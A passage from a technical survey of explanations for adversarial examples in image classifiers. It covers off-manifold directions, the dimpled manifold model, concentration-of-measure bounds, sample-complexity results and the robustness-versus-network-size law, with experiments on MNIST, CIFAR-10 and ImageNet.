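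A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues proved a second theorem. It shows that moving in a single direction, perpendicular to $P$, flips the output's sign for any input in $P$ with enough active units of the right kind, though the distance needed depends on the input. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units, $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units with the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. They regard this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique, and the theorem about the gradient doesn't need it.

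The argument also suggests two remedies:

- Start with smaller weights. The perpendicular gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights. Lowering this from $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ brings the gradient down to at most $1/\sqrt d$. If the output is of order one, the gradient then predicts that an attacker needs a change about as large as the input.
- Add an $L_2$ penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero. With step size $\eta$ and penalty $\lambda$, each step multiplies the perpendicular weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and nothing pushes them back up. After $T$ steps they have shrunk by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$.

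In an experiment with a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data. The distance hardly changed for attacks within the 32 dimensions.

This is the clearest mechanism anyone has offered for the view, but it relies on the data having exactly zero variance off the subspace. In CIFAR-10, the directions beyond the first 216 still contain 5% of the variance, so training acts on the weights there. Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem. The mechanism also doesn't explain transfer, for the same reason that random weights don't.

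### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) makes a stronger claim: training itself pulls the boundary towards the data. It proposes that this happens in two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the boundary moves until it lies close to the image manifold. In the second, it develops shallow dimples that put it on the correct side of each training image. If the images are red and blue dots on a horizontal sheet, the boundary in this model is a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, dipping just below the red dots and rising just above the blue ones, rather than a vertical wall between the red and blue regions. A short step straight up or down from an image can therefore cross the boundary and produce an adversarial example.

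According to the model, training produces very shallow dimples because a gently bent sheet is easier to produce than a sharply bent one. Such dimples are enough to classify the images confidently if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction. Adversarial training has to make the dimples deeper, which would explain why it is harder than ordinary training and lowers accuracy.

Shamir and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on points in a plane inside a three-dimensional cube. As predicted, the boundary first clung to the plane and then formed dimples. Boundaries in high dimensions can't be viewed directly, so for CIFAR-10 they measured the boundary's average distance from test images during training. The distance dropped in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, though they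 noted that the boundary was already close before training began.

For a more direct test, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. Small changes to the code trace out the directions along the manifold. They then ran PGD three times, once without restriction, once using only directions off the manifold and once using only directions along it. The table compares the average change each restricted attack needed with that of the unrestricted attack. The last column shows the result expected if the classifier were locally linear and its gradient were equally likely to point in any direction. Restricting an attack to $k$ of $n$ dimensions would then multiply the change needed by about $\sqrt{n/k}$.

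| Dataset | Colour values ($n$) | Manifold dimensions ($k$) | Attack off the manifold | Attack along the manifold | Along the manifold, if no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.03 times | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 1.01 times | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 1.02 times | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Attacks restricted to directions off the manifold work almost as well as unrestricted ones, while attacks restricted to the manifold work much worse. The attacks along the manifold made changes that people can interpret, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to turn it into a bird. But the disadvantage of staying on the manifold is about what the number of dimensions predicts for a gradient that favours no direction. It is larger than predicted only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it is only about half the predicted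 size. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much of an ordinary attack lies along the manifold. Their data therefore support the claim that most directions are unused and that attacks mostly go there, but don't show that training makes networks especially steep in those directions. In the flat case of Melamed and colleagues, training can't have much of this effect, because the upper bound on the perpendicular gradient is only twice the lower bound.

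The autoencoder's approximate manifold also missed the images by more than the attack moved them. On CIFAR-10, its reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the originals in $L_2$ distance, whereas an unrestricted attack needed a change of only 0.30. The reported mean squared error implies a smaller distance of about 0.55, which is still larger than the attack's change.

The model's account of the network trained on mislabelled adversarial images is clever but incomplete. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance $\epsilon$ below each cat and $\epsilon$ above each dog. An attack pushes the cats down by $2\epsilon$ and relabels them as dogs, and pushes the dogs up by $2\epsilon$ and relabels them as cats. If a second network trained on these images puts its boundary $\epsilon$ below those labelled "cat" and $\epsilon$ above those labelled "dog", its boundary matches the first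 network's and it classifies clean images correctly. However, a flat boundary at the height of the clean images would also separate the shifted images, with twice the margin, and all the clean images would lie exactly on it. The explanation therefore works only if the second network learns a bent boundary even though a flat one would separate its training images.

Later measurements also fit poorly with the claim that adversarial training deepens the dimples. Deeper dimples should make the boundary curve more sharply, but Paiton and colleagues found that it became flatter after adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues named transfer as the main problem their model leaves open. They hoped that the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for every network, would explain it.

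### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If all adversarial examples lay off the manifold, a network that made no mistakes on the manifold could still have them, and a defence could move each input back onto the manifold before classifying it. Some early evidence suggested that not all of them do. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and found mistakes on the spheres themselves, close to correctly classified points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the training points had covered those spheres too thinly, and that with dense sampling adversarial examples exist even when the network classifies the whole manifold correctly. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggests that some adversarial examples occur where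 the manifold folds, so leaving the manifold would explain only some of them.

Stutz and colleagues ran the most careful test. They needed a dataset with a known manifold, so they built one, called FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A program generates each image from a short code $z$ that specifies the typeface, letter and transformation, and the manifold is the set of all images the program can produce. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they trained a generative network for each class to use in place of the program.

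They first ran ordinary PGD and looked for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. On FONTS this was almost always the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The manifold has so few dimensions that a random perturbation would do much the same, so this result doesn't show a special preference either.

They then attacked the code instead of the pixels. With $\operatorname{dec}$ as the program that turns a code into an image and $f$ as the classifier, the attack solves

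$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big).$$

This attack searches only images on the manifold, or on the generative network's approximation of it. The letter or class stays fixed, so the true label should not change. Such attacks were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones, but they succeeded on all four datasets. On the handwritten characters and clothing, they made changes that a person can describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

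With more training data, the success rate of attacks on the manifold fell together with the test error, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST, while the success rate of ordinary attacks stayed about the same. Stutz and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors, natural-looking images of a kind that the network hasn't yet learned to classify. Training on them improved accuracy on clean images, especially when the training set was small.

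So adversarial examples can lie on the manifold, and moving inputs back onto it can't remove all of them. But this is weaker evidence against the view than it first seems, because attacks on the manifold usually change the pixels more than ordinary attacks do, and many would exceed a standard limit on perturbation size. The invisible, static-like perturbations that need explaining did leave the manifold, and more data did not remove them. The results on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA also depend on the generative networks, whose output was not always realistic.

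In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to make fully connected networks more robust by controlling the geometry of their hidden layers. They trained the networks one layer at a time and set a target in each layer, slightly above one, for the ratio of the distances between classes to the distances within them. On MNIST and a small greyscale version of CIFAR-10, these networks were about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones and lost accuracy more slowly under attack. In the ordinary networks, more of the variation in the hidden layers was spread over many minor directions, and Ren and colleagues take this as the reason those networks are more vulnerable. This supports the view only indirectly, because the method shapes the hidden layers and not the boundary in input space. Their main tests also used FGSM and Gaussian noise,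 which are both weaker than PGD.

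## The view that high dimension makes them unavoidable

A better network could avoid the causes described so far, such as steep logits or a boundary that runs too close to the data. In 2018 several groups of theorists argued that no classifier could do much better. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any region that isn't extremely small lies close to almost every point. So if a classifier is wrong on even a small share of inputs, almost every other input is close to one of its mistakes.

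### Concentration of measure

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Take the surface of a ball of radius 1, colour one half of it red, and then widen the red half by a distance of 0.1. In three dimensions this adds a narrow strip, and red now covers about 55% of the surface. In $n$ dimensions, widening the red half by $\epsilon$ makes it cover at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

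of the surface. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and $\epsilon=0.1$, at most one part in seven million stays uncoloured. The reason is that the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt n$. A typical point is therefore about 0.02 away from the edge of the red half, whichever half one paints.

The red region doesn't have to be half a ball. An isoperimetric inequality is a theorem about which shape of a given size has the smallest boundary; the best-known one is that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. On a sphere the corresponding shape is a round cap. If a cap and another region of the same size are widened by the same distance, the other region then covers at least as much of the sphere as the cap does. The theorems below can therefore cover every classifier, because a lower bound on how many points lie near a cap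 also holds for mistakes that take up the same area in any other shape.

### Errors in random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to noisy photographs. The noise consists of independent random numbers, one added to each of an image's $n$ colour values, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Along any one direction the noise moves the image by about $\sigma$, but its total length is about $\sigma\sqrt n$, or about 39 for $\sigma=0.1$ and $n=150{,}528$.

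Now suppose that a classifier mislabels 1% of these noisy copies and that its decision boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and a bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The boundary's distance from the clean image must therefore be

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=0.1\times 2.33=0.23,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. An attacker can reach an error with a change about 170 times shorter than the noise.

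Random noise with a total length of 0.23 would need a fluctuation of 388 standard deviations to cross the boundary, the same factor as in the linear case, so no feasible number of random tests would find the error. Stronger noise can also miss such errors. On the MNIST network that Szegedy and colleagues tested with noise, the average adversarial change had a total length of 1.6. If the boundary is flat and 1.6 away, their noise would cross it only with a fluctuation of 16 standard deviations, which is consistent with the noise causing no errors.

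Real boundaries aren't flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that a flat one is the best case. For any classifier that errs on a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For the 1% in the example, this distance is again 0.23.

This theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the clean photograph. Because the length of the noise varies so little, a classifier that errs only on images more than 38.96 away from the clean one would also err on about 1% of noisy copies. Whether clean images are close to errors is therefore an empirical question.

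Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. The prediction is rough for single images. For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the nearest "miniature poodle" error was 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different wrong answer at 0.024.

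So adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from networks that make this many mistakes in noise. That is progress, but it leaves open why networks misclassify noisy images that people read without trouble. Training on noise doesn't remove the mistakes. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of up to 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception to the link between mistakes in noise and nearby adversarial examples, since it resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise.

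### Theorems about mistakes

For the two concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound that involves no added noise. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which one a point is on. If it is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest mistake is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}.$$

If a classifier is 99% accurate on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake is at most 0.10. If it makes one mistake in ten million points, the limit is 0.23. The ReLU network in "Adversarial Spheres" made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that stayed on the sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

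A simpler network shows how such rare mistakes arise. It computes $\sum_i\alpha_i z_i^2-1$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and assigns a point to the inner sphere if the result is negative. It classifies every point correctly if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, the sum is close to the average of the 500 coefficients, so if one coefficient is 1.2 and the rest average 0.8, the network still classifies the point correctly. But an attacker can move the point along the sphere towards the axis with the coefficient of 1.2, where the sum approaches 1.2 and the network misclassifies it. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, well over half of its coefficients were outside the range, yet it made no mistakes on 20 million random points.

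With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. So the bound doesn't make them unavoidable on this dataset, but it does mean that near-perfect accuracy isn't enough to rule them out. Ordinary training also doesn't reliably preserve a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started from a perfect network, further training lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

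*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated space. It uses a function $\alpha(b)$, the largest share of the space that can remain uncovered after a region containing at least half of it widens by $b$. If a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, then more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of a mistake, and at least $1-\alpha(b_2)$ of all inputs lie within $b_1+b_2$ of one.

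The proof is by contradiction. Call a point safe if it is more than $b_1$ from every mistake, and suppose that at least half of the space is safe. Widening the safe region by $b_1$ would leave out at most $\alpha(b_1)$ of the space, which is less than the error rate, so the widened region would contain a mistake. That mistake would be within $b_1$ of a safe point, which contradicts the definition of safe.

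For spheres, cubes and many other standard spaces, $\alpha(b)$ falls so quickly that a change of about $1/\sqrt n$ of the input's length is enough. The theorems for random networks give the same scale, but this result holds for every classifier with a fixed error rate. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time if the coordinates are independent. Pixels in photographs aren't independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the space of images is concentrated.

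### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the classifier make mistakes. They place images in the cube $[0,1]^n$ and consider a class $c$ to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. They also assume that no image is more than $U_c$ times as likely in this class as it would be in uniform static. A random image from the class then has an adversarial example within $L_2$ distance $\epsilon$, or is already misclassified, with probability at least

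$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The exponent comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original. The proof widens the part of the cube that belongs to the other classes. That part fills at least half the cube, so widening it leaves very little of the cube uncovered. The share of class $c$'s images that lie in the uncovered region is at most $U_c$ times that region's volume.

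For uniform static, $U_c=1$. A budget of $\epsilon=1$ then reaches more than 99% of images, and it amounts to less than one grey level per value when spread over 150,528 colour values. But the guarantee weakens as $U_c$ grows. If a class used only nine tenths of the range of each colour value, its density would be $(1/0.9)^{150{,}528}$ times that of static, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until the budget reached about 71, or 47 grey levels per value. Real photographs are far more restricted than this.

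The theorem also does not guarantee adversarial examples within the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, even for uniform static. For example, if a classifier depends only on whether the first colour value is above one half, an attacker may have to change that value by as much as 0.5. This is a tiny $L_2$ change to a large image, but it is about sixteen times the $L_\infty$ budget.

A different assumption comes from Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They suppose that a generator $g$ produces every image from a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve, and that moving $z$ by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times as much. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share that can be pushed into another class by a change of length $\eta$ is at least

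$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. If we scale the images to a typical length of about $\sqrt d$, a change of $2L$ is relatively small when $d$ is large and the generator is smooth. The relevant dimension is the number of random numbers the generator takes as input, not the number of pixels, so the bound weakens if natural images vary in only a few dozen independent ways.

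The bound also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision resists small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

### How much the bounds explain

A limit that applies to every classifier can explain the weakness of current networks only if those networks are close to it. Fawzi and colleagues estimated their bound with a generator that uses 100 random numbers per image. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that changing an image by 10% of its length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of only 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary network, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. The bound would therefore allow a classifier 500 times as robust as the ordinary network.

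MNIST shows a similar gap. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of mistakes that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. Their convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, but the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Unlike a sphere, real data have a direction in which they vary most, and the larger distance was achieved by placing the artificial mistakes at one end of it.

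Shafahi and colleagues themselves argued that dimension is not the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness then grows in proportion to the image's side length. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, however, the size of the change needed to fool a network grew about as the theorem predicts, which suggests that the extra weakness came from training. They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of inputs and also ten classes. CIFAR-10 was much easier to attack, which they attribute to the greater variety of its images. They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's budget and the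 norm.

Another objection is that natural images may not be near the edges of the regions that classifiers assign to them, even though most points in a high-dimensional region are. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that the argument from high dimension fails if natural images all sit near the centre.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) worked out when robust classifiers can exist. Their condition is that nearly all of a class's probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such a class "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a phenomenon that has nearly the opposite effect here.

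Robustness requires localisation. The points that are safe from changes of length $\epsilon$ are those left after removing a layer of thickness $\epsilon$ from the edge of the classifier's region for their class. If the inputs are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of the region's volume remains. For 3,072 dimensions and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is about $4\times10^{-14}$. A robust classifier needs almost all of at least one class to lie within what remains of its region.

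Concentrating each class in a small region isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that an image from one class rarely fall within $2\epsilon$ of another class's region. If each region misses at most a share $\delta$ of its class, and this happens with probability at most $\gamma$, then some classifier is wrong under attack on at most $\delta+\gamma$ of the images. That classifier assigns to each class all points within $\epsilon$ of its region, and picks a single class for any point where these expanded regions overlap.

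In an example from Pal and colleagues, one class lies within 0.1 of a point on a high-dimensional sphere, crowded towards that point so that all distances up to 0.1 are equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary between them is robust, since a change of 0.01 can move only about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second across it. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues still holds, but it guarantees nothing here because $U_c$ is infinite. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists, but they give no general way to train one.

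### Raising the resolution of real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumptions and the role of dimension on real images. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures that the network has to assign to one of ten image generators. They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 480,000. For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs in four ways: normally, with JPEG compression of the inputs, with denoising, and with adversarial training, for a total of 192 networks.

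To measure localisation, they fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and computed

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}.$$

This was feasible only for images of 32 to 96 pixels a side. Over that range, the average $\lambda$ for the seeds rose from 0.80 to 2.91, and the other datasets showed the same trend. Even at 0.80, the cube theorem is useless unless the typical change is at least half the full range of a colour value, whereas real attacks need changes of a few grey levels or less.

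The exact values of $\lambda$ are doubtful. The seed classes had only 300 original photographs each, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, cropped and filtered until they had more images than dimensions. A box around such copies is probably smaller than the true class. Also, most of the localisation is common to the whole dataset. At 96 pixels, the box around all the seed images already had a $\lambda$ of 2.31. This undermines the assumption that images spread through the cube, but we can learn little from it about how far apart the classes are.

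The attacks still became easier as resolution rose. For each image size, the table shows the change that was enough to fool the most robust of the 16 networks on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The paper gives mean squared changes, which are converted here into typical grey levels per colour value and total $L_2$ length.

| Dataset | Grey levels, 64 pixels | Grey levels, 400 pixels | Total length, 64 pixels | Total length, 400 pixels |
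|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change per colour value shrank on all three datasets, but the total length grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6. It would have grown by a factor of 6.25 if fooling the networks had required the same change per value at every image size, and not at all if a fixed length had been enough, as it is for uniform static in a cube. Higher resolution therefore helped the attacker, but by less than the cube theorem would suggest.

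Part of this trend may come from how the networks were adversarially trained. At every resolution, the training attacks took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had a fixed $L_2$ length, as is usual in this version of PGD, training covered changes of length up to 2 on both small and large images, which gave the large ones less protection per pixel. But ordinarily trained networks showed the trend too. For one of them, a MobileNet (a compact convolutional network), the mean squared change on the food images fell 28-fold.

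Targeted attacks also became easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, in the cube, forcing a particular wrong answer requires a change that is longer by only a limited amount, because widening a small target region by a fixed amount makes it cover half the space. In their experiments, targeted attacks needed roughly two to four times the mean squared change of untargeted ones. This ratio fell as resolution increased for the images of seeds and food, but not consistently for the AI-generated pictures.

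The theorems can't explain these results, because these images don't satisfy their assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't settle whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The design is at least a plausible cause. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that in many standard designs, before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components grows as the square root of the number of inputs. If those components are of similar size, the gradient's $L_2$ length stays constant, as in the theorems for random weights, and the change needed per pixel shrinks as resolution increases, regardless of the data.

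### Networks that use few of the available features

In work for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Lu, Gao, Xu and colleagues at the University of Iowa also attribute the effect of dimension to the network. They argue that a trained network compresses its input, so its answer effectively depends on only a small subset of the meaningful features. They conclude that the network's worst-case robustness can be much lower than an ideal classifier's, and that more input dimensions can reduce it further. *Trust but Verify* (2019), from the same university, had already proposed the compression hypothesis, with the example of an MNIST network that reduces 784 pixels to ten scores.

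Compression would bring the decision boundary closer to each class, as a simple case shows. Suppose two classes differ by an amount $a$ in each of $n$ inputs. A boundary halfway between them that uses every input is $a\sqrt n/2$ away from each class. If the classifier uses only $k$ of the inputs, the distance falls to $a\sqrt k/2$. If it uses 100 of 10,000 inputs, an attacker needs a change only a tenth as long, though the classifier may still be right on every clean image.

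One such classifier separates the two spheres. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, in 2,000 dimensions, it can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still misclassify only about one point in $10^{14}$. Requiring high accuracy therefore does little to make a network use all the evidence available to it. If compression is the cause, adversarial examples are avoidable, because the ideal classifier in the comparison is more robust on the same high-dimensional inputs.

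## The view that robustness needs more than accuracy does

A robust classifier might exist even though ordinary training does not find it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The theorems about high dimension were attempts to show that no robust classifier exists. The explanations below assume that one does, and differ on what it would take to find it.

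### More data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the sample complexity of accuracy and robustness, meaning the number of training examples that each requires. They used a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an unknown list $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, each typically of magnitude 1. An example is

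$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g,$$

where $g$ is random noise from a standard bell curve, drawn separately for each coordinate. If $\sigma$ is no more than a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy. The learner simply uses $w=yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier.

If $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$, and every entry of $\theta$ is $1$ or $-1$, each weight is the right value plus noise five times as large. For a new example from the positive class, the score $w\cdot x$ is still 10,000 on average, because the signal adds up over all the coordinates. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the new example, so their products mostly cancel. The score therefore typically fluctuates by only about 2,600 and almost never falls below zero.

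As with any linear classifier, an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The weights have an average magnitude of about 4, nearly all of it noise, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 lowers the score by about 20,000 and changes the predicted class of almost every example. If the learner averages ten training examples instead, the noise in each weight drops from 5 to 1.6. The same attack then lowers the score by about 7,500, and the classifier withstands it on more than 99% of examples.

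Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows as $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. A single example is enough for accuracy if $\sigma^2$ is at most a small multiple of $\sqrt d$. When $\sigma^2$ is at that limit, robustness takes on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every algorithm is wrong on nearly half of the attacked inputs on average. The attacker computes the best estimate of $\theta$ from the training examples, subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Both classes are then centred on zero, and nobody with only the training examples can tell them apart. With so little data, the estimate's entries are small enough to fit within the budget. The same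 perturbation works against every classifier trained on those examples, so adversarial examples transfer in this model.

The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every pixel is $+1$ or $-1$, and a classifier can first round each pixel to the nearer value. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. MNIST images are nearly binary, and adding a rounding layer reduced the data that a robust MNIST network needed. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

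Their experiments support the claim that too little data is part of the problem. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack, but was right on only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Some of the extra data can be unlabelled, because a network can learn from unlabelled images to keep its answer stable under small changes. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used such images to improve robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

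Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn doubted that a shortage of data could be the main cause of adversarial examples. Suppose the true problem is one of $N$ possibilities, each of which has a robust classifier. A learner could test all $N$ classifiers on attacked training examples and keep the best. A bad candidate is unlikely to do well on many examples by luck, so the number of examples required grows only with $\log N$. Even if $N$ is exponential in the input dimension $d$, the number required is only proportional to $d$. A similar bound holds if a generative network of moderate size can produce images close to those of each class. Robustness may therefore need more data than accuracy, but under these assumptions it doesn't need exponentially more. However, testing every candidate can take exponential time.

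### A larger network

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. If a classifier's score for an image is 1 and the decision boundary is at 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least $1/L$ to change the classification. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small Lipschitz constant requires a large network. If a function with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise level, then, up to logarithmic factors,

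$$L\;\ge\;c\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $c$ depends on the noise and on how close the fit is. About $n$ parameters are usually enough to fit $n$ examples, but the function is then steep, with $L$ of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping $L$ constant takes about $nd$ parameters. That many are also enough, since one can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point, which takes $d+1$ numbers per point.

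The theorem assumes that the labels are partly random, that the parameters are not astronomically large, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that isoperimetry gives a stronger bound than the standard inequality for bounded quantities (Hoeffding's) whenever $L$ is below about $\sqrt d$.

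For labels that are random choices of $+1$ and $-1$, the proof runs roughly as follows:

- Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry, it can't be near $+1$ on a sizeable share of inputs and near $-1$ on another. It takes at least one of the two values with a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
- The chance that it fits all $n$ examples is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
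- A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ functions that differ noticeably.
- The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke tried the law on MNIST in a discussion they called "highly speculative". For $d$ they used the effective dimension of the data manifold, which they took to be between 15 and 150. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, this gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The 3 million figure is within the law's range and far above the 60,000 or so parameters that fitting alone would suggest.

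For ImageNet, they predicted that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had at most about one billion. The prediction assumed an effective dimension in the thousands. One estimate they cite is about 40, which with 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, a size researchers had already reached. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the effective dimension, which nobody knows well.

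It is also unclear how much the law explains about the networks that people attack. MNIST labels contain little noise, and the bound doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise. The Lipschitz constant also measures the steepest slope anywhere, whereas adversarial examples occur near almost every image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data and still have an exponentially small average squared slope. The law therefore doesn't show that a network that is too small must be vulnerable at typical inputs.

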